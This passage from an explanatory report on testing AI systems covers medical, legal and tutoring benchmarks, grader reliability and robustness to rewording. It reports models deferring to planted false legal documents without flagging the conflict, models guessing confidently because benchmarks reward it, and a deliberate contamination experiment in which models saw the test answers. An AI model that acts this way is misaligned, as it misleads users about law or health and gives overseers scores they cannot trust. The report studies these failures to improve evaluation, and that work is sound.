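NOHARM's grader has the same difficulty with obvious steps. If a plan starts a drug that requires regular blood tests but does not mention the tests, the grader may record an omission even though most doctors would order them anyway. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grading is strict and note that many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor may not treat as part of the question. They suggest that some of these "errors" would be the fault of a clinician who followed the plan blindly. The share of omissions therefore overstates the danger more when an experienced doctor uses the model than when a patient at home does, because the patient cannot fill in the missing step.

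The cases are also mostly puzzling but non-urgent problems from outpatient care, and the raters came mainly from academic hospitals. Each case is a single written exchange without the patient's full records, and specialists had added details that a real request might lack. The 2.9% and 24.6% are rates on 100 selected cases, so a clinic should not expect the same rates among its own patients.

A test also loses value once developers can train on it. In June 2026 the researchers released 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. To see what cheating would look like, they gave one model the public answers in its prompt and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern.

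Companies now advertise their results. In November 2026 the medical publisher Medscape announced that its model had scored 88.6% on "NOHARM v2", against 86.2% for the best competitor with a published score. Developers can get an independent check by submitting a connection to their model to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, whose organisers run the tests themselves.

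### HealthBench and a conflicting ranking

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) covers a wider range of situations, with 5,000 health conversations, many of them with laypeople. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing criteria and giving each one between −10 and +10 points. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets. The criteria can reward clear explanations or requests for missing information, neither of which NOHARM scores separately. A successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), uses real chats between clinicians and AI.

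*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the points without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its own criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes them easier to justify, but a patient with three illnesses may not fit any guideline, and then it is hard to avoid relying on specialists' judgement.

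The physicians who checked HealthBench's grading also disagreed at times, and the design makes it hard to find out why. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases it analysed had exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements were one against one. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can distinguish a lasting difference of opinion from a careless mistake. A team writing its own test can avoid both problems by using at least three raters per case and having them grade some cases twice.

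A rubric can also miss an error that its writers did not anticipate. If an answer meets every criterion and then adds a false statement about a drug, the score may not change. *When Rubrics Fail* (Pan et al., 2026) looks for such gaps by planting errors in answers and having a grader score the original and altered versions separately. A team can do the same with its own rubric before relying on it.

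HealthBench and NOHARM lead to opposite conclusions about clinical tools. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models beat the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT scored 88.0% on HealthBench conversations, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. On questions from practising clinicians, the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

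According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence replied that common benchmark questions had leaked to the general models. Leaked questions would help those models on old public tests but not on NOHARM's private cases, so leakage is consistent with both results, though they don't prove it happened. The two studies also scored different things, and NOHARM penalises dangerous omissions especially heavily. A hospital choosing between products should test all of them on its own cases.

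Stanford HAI's *MedArena* avoids old questions by having clinicians type in their own. They see answers from two randomly chosen models and pick the one they prefer. This shows which answers clinicians find useful, but a clinician who doesn't know that a patient needs a scan won't mark an answer down for not mentioning it.

### Checking the law behind a legal claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that the obvious test of a legal answer, whether the cases it cites exist, catches only the simplest failure. In their example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The relevant rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but its next part allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer that says yes and cites the first part would pass a check that the citation exists and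 is relevant, yet the user might give up on day 31 with about a month left to appeal.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose to test instead for "legal warrant", which depends on the claim, the authority behind it and the context, including the court, the date and the stage of the case. A claim is warranted if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date and has the legal force that the answer gives it. Graders check only claims that could change what the user does, such as a deadline.

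The proposal distinguishes eight ways to fail. The examples here are invented and concern a tenant facing eviction.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | The answer cites a housing case that no court decided |
| Attribution | It cites a real case about deposits to support a claim about notice |
| Authority status | It presents a dissenting judge's opinion as binding law |
| Jurisdiction | It gives the notice period of another state |
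| Time | It gives a notice period that the legislature has since changed |
| Stage of the case | It explains how to contest a claim that the court has already decided |
| False premise | It accepts the tenant's mistaken belief that she has missed the deadline |
| Overreach | It calls the notice valid without knowing the date on it |

Graders separately judge whether the system gave the right kind of response. Depending on the case, it should answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false premise or decline. On a high-risk question, a system that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for its response, however helpful the rest of the answer is.

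The evidence for the proposal is still thin. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six difficult prompts and three answers to each by hand, then labelled the 42 pairs of claims and sources in them. Answers that cited a real, relevant rule often failed on warrant, and blanket refusals withheld information that the law supported. This shows that the labels can separate good answers from bad ones, but they tested no deployed system, so it does not show how often real tools fail. The method is also expensive, because someone with legal training has to check which claims matter and the benchmark needs a fixed copy of the law as it stood on each test date.

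### Questions as laypeople write them

In the appeal example, the user mentions the opponent, but people without lawyers often omit such facts. Lou and Shin note that 98% of tenants in New York eviction proceedings in 2013 had no lawyer.

Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams, and made them messier to show what a benchmark for such users might look like. In one version they added a typing error every two, three or four words, and in others they put sentences about beautiful scenery around the question or scattered them through it. Three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin call this a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. The models are old, few people make a mistake in every second word, and the experiment did not test questions with missing facts, which may be the most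 serious fault in real requests.

In an older experiment they cite, laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts in a mock online court, and the laypeople reported the legally relevant details less effectively. This suggests a better benchmark, which could give a model both drafts and measure the gap between its two answers. The drafts would sometimes need different answer keys, because when a layperson leaves out the decisive fact, the best response is to ask for it.

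### Scoring how a tutor teaches

A tutoring test also needs more than an answer key. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya et al., 2025) grades replies to pupils' mistakes on eight dimensions, including whether the tutor recognises the mistake, finds where it occurred, avoids giving away the answer and offers guidance the pupil can act on. *TutorBench* (Scale AI, 2025) has 1,490 examples, each with its own criteria, covering explanations suited to the pupil, feedback on the pupil's work and useful hints. None of the 16 models in the original study scored above 56%, although newer models may do much better.

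Teachers could also build a test the way NOHARM's specialists did. Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. Teachers might list possible replies and rate each one. Asking whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2 would rate highly, because the pupil can then see that the answer is too small. Giving the correct answer, 5/6, might get a middling rating, and praising 2/5 as correct would get the lowest. The severity scale would need a different basis, such as how long the misunderstanding is likely to last. A good rating would show only that teachers approve of the reply, and a trial would be needed to find out whether pupils learn from it.

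### When AI graders agree

Tests like these produce too much text for experts to grade by hand. NOHARM has 1,100 versions of its cases, and each system answers in prose. The results therefore depend on whether AI graders are reliable, and the evidence on this seems contradictory.

Wu and colleagues compared their grader with three physicians on 1,410 decisions about whether an answer contained a given action. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The grader's kappa with the physicians was 0.804, and the physicians' kappa with one another was 0.784. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for the review step barely changed the result.

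By contrast, *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites work by Nasser in which AI judges had almost no agreement with one another on absolute scores, although each was consistent with itself. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.042.

Both results can hold because the graders had different tasks. NOHARM's grader makes a narrow decision, such as whether a plan tells the patient to stop a drug, and specialists have already decided how much harm the error would do. A model that scores harm from 0 to 1 must also decide how much harm each score represents, and models do this very differently. When Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, one model's scores for social harm averaged about twice the panel's mean, and another's scores for factual harm averaged 0.4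 times the mean.

Judges can rank answers identically and still disagree on every score. If one judge gives three answers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, alpha is below zero. Either judge would work for a team that only needs to know which of two systems is better. But if a team plans to release a system once its harm score falls below 0.4, the first judge's scores would lead it to release the system and the second's would lead it to hold the system back.

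Judges sometimes differ in which answers they rate as better, as well as in how they use the scale. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models judge 200 samples and found that they agreed about as much on rankings as on scores. On one measure, alpha was only 0.42, well below the usual minimum of 0.67.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa and alpha may also look poor when almost every answer gets the same label. Suppose two judges each flag 3 of 100 answers as harmful, and only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 96 answers, but their kappa is about 0.31. The low kappa is a useful warning here, because the harmful answers are the ones that matter and the judges mostly flag different ones.

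High agreement does not prove that a grader is good either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that repeat their own verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Some statistics mostly reflect the answers in the test rather than the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a common reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for an AI judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts.

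NOHARM's comparison with physicians is stronger evidence than agreement between models, but it covers only how actions are matched. If the physicians also counted implied advice as missing, they would agree closely with the grader, and both would be too strict. A team should therefore have its experts grade a few hundred of its own system's answers and discuss whether the rules make sense. It should check agreement on severe errors separately, because a grader can miss most of them and still have a high overall kappa. It should also repeat the comparison whenever it changes the grading model, or it may mistake a more lenient grader for a safer system.

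## Testing whether answers survive changes in wording and detail

Once a team has cases with agreed answers, it can test whether the system's answers depend on how a question is worded. NOHARM did this with 1,000 variants of its cases, and the same procedure works for a tenants' advice service or an essay marker.

### Running the test

Suppose a parent writes to a clinic's chatbot: "My son is six. He has had a fever for two days and has refused to drink since this morning. Does he need to be seen today?" The clinic's doctors agree that he does. The team testing the chatbot writes several altered versions of the message, for example with spelling mistakes or an added sentence about the family's recent move, and the doctors check that the correct answer to each is still yes.

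When a program rewrites test questions, it is essential to check that their meaning hasn't changed. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) used a program to replace medical terms with synonyms, and in one example it replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". If a model gets that question wrong, the rewriting may be the cause.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had physicians answer both the original and altered cases, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers could then repeat their analysis without the cases where the alteration had changed the physicians' majority advice.

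The team should also write a few versions that change the right answer, such as one where the boy is drinking normally. Otherwise a chatbot that sends everyone to a doctor would look perfectly stable.

Next, the team sends every version, including the original, several times, each time in a new conversation, to measure how much the answers vary by chance. In *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, researchers asked a medical chatbot called Prof. Valmed 130 questions four times each. The experts' ratings of the answers differed between repetitions for 17 questions (13.1%).

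The scoring can be brittle too. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined the official exact-match scorer for DROP, a reading benchmark. The scorer gave full marks to a set of right answers, but only 33.3% when the researchers rewrote them in other valid forms. Before counting a changed answer as a model failure, a team should check that its scorer accepts different spellings, date formats and units.

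### Calculating the scores

Besides average accuracy, the results give two numbers. The first is the share of cases the system answers correctly in every variant, which shows how often a user could rely on it however they phrased the question. The second is the flip rate, the share of altered versions whose answer differs from the answer to the original.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model answers every variant of a case correctly. Suppose each case has five variants and the model gets each variant right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right in $0.9^5$, or 59%, of cases. If it instead fails all five variants of the same few cases, it gets all five right in 90% of cases. With independent errors, the share would fall from 81% with two variants to 35% with ten, so a team should compare systems only on the same number of variants and runs.

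A team should compare the flip rate with a baseline from the repeated runs. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of runs, two runs of the identical question will disagree $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%, of the time. A flip rate of 18% between the original and an altered version would therefore not be evidence that the wording matters, while 30% would be. The team should also count flips in each direction separately, because the average may not change if ten patients move from "go to hospital" to "stay at home" and ten move the other way.

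*Humanity's First Exam* applies this kind of scoring to current models. It has 136 groups of four closely related tasks, and it ran each task six times on 18 models. It then estimated how often a model would get all four tasks in a group right on four attempts each, which takes 16 right answers. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and passed this stricter test on 92.4% of groups. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of single answers right but passed on only 63.0% of groups. The gap between the two models was 6.6 points on single answers and 29.4 points on the stricter test.

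Errors on the four tasks in a group were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon got individual tasks right 93.8% of the time. It would get all four tasks right in 77.4% of groups if its errors were fully independent, and in 93.8% if they fully coincided. The measured figure was 80.5%. A model that failed one task in a group could usually do the other three, so a test with one wording per case would miss many failures.

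Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from tasks it sometimes got right. Asking several times and keeping the most common answer could help only with those tasks it sometimes got right.

Variants of one case don't count as separate cases when a team calculates its margin of error. If a model gets every variant right in 90 of 100 cases, its 90% score has a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, however many variants each case has.

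### Kinds of change

The table shows six kinds of change that researchers have tested, with invented examples based on the message about the boy with a fever.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Format | The parent has to receive one of four lettered answers |
| Typing errors and tone | "pls help im so scared, he wont drink" |
| Irrelevant facts | The family moved house last week |
| Altered answer options | The right option becomes "None of the other answers" |
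| Pressure from an authority | An aunt who is a nurse, but has not seen him, says it can wait |
| False premise | The parent asks which antibiotic cures a virus |

The last example differs from the others because the model should correct the parent instead of answering the question as asked.

### Typing errors, wording and tone

Alkaeed tested five models on medical exam questions, with 100 questions in each condition. The models gave valid responses to 98–99% of the original questions, 96% after word substitutions and 93–95% after changes to the sentence structure. Alkaeed calls this accuracy in the conclusion, but a valid response can still be wrong. The other scores measure how closely a response resembles the reference answer. Alkaeed acknowledges that they can miss a negation, so "chest pain" and "no chest pain" might score as similar. The models, which include GPT-3.5, are also old,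 so the study is weak evidence about how often rewording makes current medical advice wrong.

*Sense and Sensitivity* gives better evidence because it includes a human comparison. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote 1,954 medical cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the message more colourful or more anxious. Ten physicians and five models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians, at 91.7% against 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the tone was more colourful.

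The table shows the average change in accuracy for cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same.

| Who answered | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

MedGemma, the most stable model, was also the least accurate on the original cases. None of these models is current. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, and a rewrite could have changed the medical content even if the majority advice stayed the same. But the physicians worked from the same rewrites, so a faulty one should have affected them too.

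*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only gender or style changed. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered non-clinical text in patient messages. According to MIT News, the changes affected advice to female patients more, and a higher percentage of women were wrongly told not to seek care. In the 2026 study, by contrast, the models tended to recommend too much care, and altered wording often made this worse. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and the change, so a clinic has to measure it on its own system.

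### Irrelevant facts and the ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives health guidance to the public, in January 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether friends or family had played down or exaggerated the symptoms. In each of its 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

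Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but this does not prove that the advice was equal. The estimated difference between Black and white patients in how often the advice was not urgent enough ranged from about −8 to +14 percentage points.

When a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message, the banner appeared in none, even though such results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The researchers then tested five more scenarios, and across all seven the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases.

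The study became better known for finding that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency responses. This figure comes from 64 responses to two scenarios, each presented with and without test results. One was a severe asthma attack and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in 128 further responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. The result therefore shows that the service could miss an emergency repeatedly, but not that it misses half of all emergencies.

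### Answer options and response format

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" in 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, both reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%.

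Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. But the new questions may simply be harder, since a test-taker has to reject every listed option instead of recognising the best one. The study had no human comparison that could separate these explanations.

Changing how a model is allowed to reply can matter as much as changing the question. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) gave each of five models a severe asthma case 25 times with a forced choice among four letters and 25 times with free-text answers. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 16% of the forced-choice answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in free text. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats. A team should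 therefore test a system in the format it will use, especially if the software turns advice into a category that decides who sees a doctor first.

### Friends, parents and legal documents

In the ChatGPT Health test, a friend's reassurance or alarm changed the advice only in borderline cases, where either of two levels of urgency was reasonable. The share of responses that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, and most of the shifted advice was still medically acceptable. This looks like a modest weakness, unlike the missing helpline banner.

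*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports that pressure from the user does not always make a model less safe. Three older models answered 300 questions about children's health, some written to sound like parents demanding a definite answer. Safety scores were slightly higher on these questions, by up to 1.09 points out of 15. But the demanding questions were not altered versions of the others, so they may have differed in other ways. The scoring also counted phrases such as "see a doctor", which can appear in bad advice. The paper gives the number of demanding questions as 150 in its design and 30 in its analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

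In law, a more serious risk is that a model relies on an official-looking document that is wrong. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one regulation repeals another. Seven models answered them without documents, with the relevant documents, and with versions in which details such as dates or the scope of a rule had been changed to imply a wrong answer. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material. The researchers ran the same test with medical questions.

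| Model | Subject | No documents | Sound documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EU law | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Medicine | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | EU law | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Medicine | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | EU law | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

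Most of these models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because the documents led them to particular wrong answers. Altering only a fifth of the passages lowered a smaller GPT-OSS model's score on EU law from 88.4% with sound documents to 35.7%.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer to false authority more in law than in medicine, but their results support this only for the two GPT-OSS models. With misleading documents, the other five models had about as low accuracy in medicine as in law, and four of them were less accurate in medicine. The claim that larger models defer more also fits the legal results but not the medical ones, where the GPT-OSS models were misled least.

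It is also somewhat unclear what a model should do with an altered statute, since a lawyer given a copy with the wrong date might rely on it too. But the models had often answered correctly without any documents, then switched to a wrong answer when given the altered statute, without flagging the conflict. A legal team can test for this by planting a repealed rule among its sources and counting how often the system flags it.

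### False premises and familiar puzzles

*Humanity's First Exam* includes questions about events that never happened and well-known riddles with one detail changed. In about 8% of all wrong answers on the exam, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a riddle. Another AI model classified the errors, so the figure is approximate. People make the same mistake. When the researchers tried out a question about an invented event, three of four people named a real treaty in reply.

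A professional version of the altered riddle might be a standard contract with one unusual clause that changes the right answer. A model that answers as if the contract were entirely standard would still look stable in a test that includes only changes that don't affect the right answer.

### Applying the test to marking

A school could test an automatic essay marker by changing the pupil's name, or by adding a note that another teacher gave the essay full marks, and checking whether the mark changes. Adding spelling mistakes would be a fair test only if the marking scheme ignores spelling. To test an AI tutor, teachers could write the same misconception about fractions in the words of several pupils and check that each version gets equally useful help.

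Human marking varies too, so the school should not expect perfect stability. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 people graded computing work with a shared marking scheme. The graders hardly agreed with one another, and individual graders were inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

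If an AI marker's scores vary by chance about as much as a teacher's, the school might reasonably accept it. A difference that depends on the pupil's name is worse, even if it is smaller, because it always disadvantages the same pupils and does not average out over a year of essays.

### Why small changes matter

One likely cause is that models learn shortcuts, which are features of the text that often go with an answer in the training data but do not determine it. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) offers direct evidence that models use a patient's gender to make clinical predictions. Researchers found where three models represent gender, and changing that internal signal changed predictions such as the patient's risk of depression. Using gender is not always a mistake, because depression is more common among women. The experiment does not explain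 why models react to an anxious tone or a spelling mistake.

There is strong evidence that models use patterns in exam questions as shortcuts. When Molfetta and colleagues removed the questions from legal exam items and left only the four options, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right one 65.4% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing. When they restored the question but replaced the right option with a statement that none of the others was correct, it scored only 51.8%. In medicine, it scored 52.2% from the options alone and 62.7% with the right option replaced. Models may have memorized some of these items, or they may use differences in how right options tend to be worded. Either way, part of a high exam score does not come from working through the problem in the question. These shortcuts cannot explain brittleness in ordinary conversation, because a message from a tenant, for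 example, has no answer options.

Some failures seem to happen because the model reasons too little before it answers. *Humanity's First Exam* tested models at different levels of reasoning effort. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased the share of mathematical and rule-following groups it passed from 55.1% to 97.5%, but the share of visual groups rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The model evidently could do the text tasks but did not always do them correctly at low effort. The smaller drops for reasoning models in the study by Bedi and colleagues fit this explanation, though those models also differ in other ways.

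Why models defer to authority is less certain. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful teaches them to agree with what they are given, and that reasoning models are better at justifying it. Their experiment measures deference but does not test either cause. Doing so would require comparing versions of the same model with and without the relevant training.

Sometimes one version of a task is much harder than the others. One spatial task in *Humanity's First Exam* had four versions, and 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That version accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three accounted for 11 combined. When several unrelated models fail the same version of a case, the team's experts should recheck it, since it may be ambiguous. If they find nothing wrong with it, the models share a weakness that switching providers probably won't fix.

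### Hostile tests and ordinary use

Critics object that such tests exaggerate how often ordinary users encounter failures because they are designed to find them, and this is clearly true of some tests. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used AI agents that altered medical questions for up to five rounds, choosing each new attack after seeing the previous reply. This overturned 94% of initially correct answers. That figure measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds, and very few patients behave that way.

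*Humanity's First Exam* has a milder form of the same bias, because it includes only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Its scores are useful for comparing models, but they underestimate reliability on simple tasks in general.

OpenAI raised the same objection to the ChatGPT Health test, telling Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues add that its prompt resembled an exam because it forced a choice and allowed no follow-up questions. They tested five models on 17 cases of their own. The models chose the right level of urgency in 63.6% of responses to exam-style prompts and 70.1% of responses to messages written as a patient might write them.

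This supports the criticism of the 52% figure, but it does not show that the models are reliable, because they still missed the expected level in about 30% of responses to the natural messages. Claude Opus 4.6, which got asthma right every time in the 25-run comparison, recommended emergency care in only 7 of the 16 versions of the original study's asthma prompt, which differed only in details such as race, sex and a friend's opinion. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they used cases written by AI models.

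Results for newer models look better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its 150 responses, and in 4 of 50 responses about high-risk cases. The cases and scoring differ from those of the ChatGPT Health test, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much OpenAI's models have improved.

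Ordinary use can also be harder than a test. The altered cases in most of these studies still contain all the important facts, but people in the experiment by Bean and colleagues often left some out.

A team can measure how often each kind of variation occurs in its own service by collecting a sample of real messages, with permission, and counting. It can then weight the test results by those frequencies. If 20% of messages have an anxious tone and accuracy is 10 percentage points lower on those, overall accuracy falls by 2 points. For a service that answers 50,000 messages a month, that is 1,000 extra wrong answers each month.

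Testers should count failures in rare but dangerous cases separately, because an average would hide them. A clinic may receive only a few messages a year in which a parent repeats a relative's reassurance about a seriously ill child. Its test should still include several, and a single answer advising the parent to wait should delay the release until the team finds the cause.

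## Why models are confident when wrong, and when a system should decline to answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such answers to pre-training, which makes some false statements likely, and to the tests developers use afterwards, which reward a model for guessing when it is unsure.

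### How pre-training produces false statements

The argument starts with judging whether statements are valid, which is easier than writing valid ones. In the test, a model has to tell valid statements from random errors, with equal numbers of each. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. The model accepts a statement if that probability is above a cut-off of 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise.

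A model that judges badly will also write badly. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, it gives the truth too little probability, and most of the remainder goes to false statements because there are so many more of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times (\text{misjudgement rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

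Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the training statements clear the cut-off and how often the model's own statements do. Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if the gap were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. If the last two terms are negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of statements will write false ones at least 20% of the time.

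Birthdays are an extreme case for the bound. No pattern reveals a stranger's birthday, so a model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. The bound is then $2 \times 50\% - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which is how often a random guess would be wrong.

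Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has never seen, and so has to guess, from the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once, the chance that the next birthday from the same source concerns somebody new is also about 20%. A base model has to guess those, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

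The formal guarantee is weaker than this rule of thumb for small collections of facts, because it subtracts a term that shrinks slowly as the number of training examples grows. If 20% of facts are seen once and calibration is perfect, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

Base models rarely get national capitals wrong, because these appear many times in the training text. By the same reasoning, they should do worst on details that appear only once, such as a fee at one county court or a dose in a single case report.

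Invented court cases fit this explanation less well. Publications usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented references, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*. They suggest that the problem is in the model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If that is right, a law firm should have its system look up citations instead of recalling them.

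### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most benchmarks would then give it a lower score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for that answer, and the tenth gave partial credit.

Suppose a medical model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and would get 6 of the other 30 right by guessing. It scores 76 if it guesses on those 30 and 70 if it abstains. Guessing ranks higher, although it produces 24 wrong answers and abstaining produces none. The *Nature* version gives a real example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

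The alternative is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model so in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence that the examiner wants. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than $t$ confident. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With the 3-point penalty, the medical model that guesses scores $76 - 24 \times 3 = 4$, while the one that abstains still scores 70. Several school and university entrance exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

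The *Nature* version tested how this affects the case for a simple safeguard. Four models answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put some off by a point.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
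|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but all four lost accuracy. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated the scoring, it improved the score of every model at every penalty.

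Stating the penalty also made the models abstain more, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. These models are about a year old.

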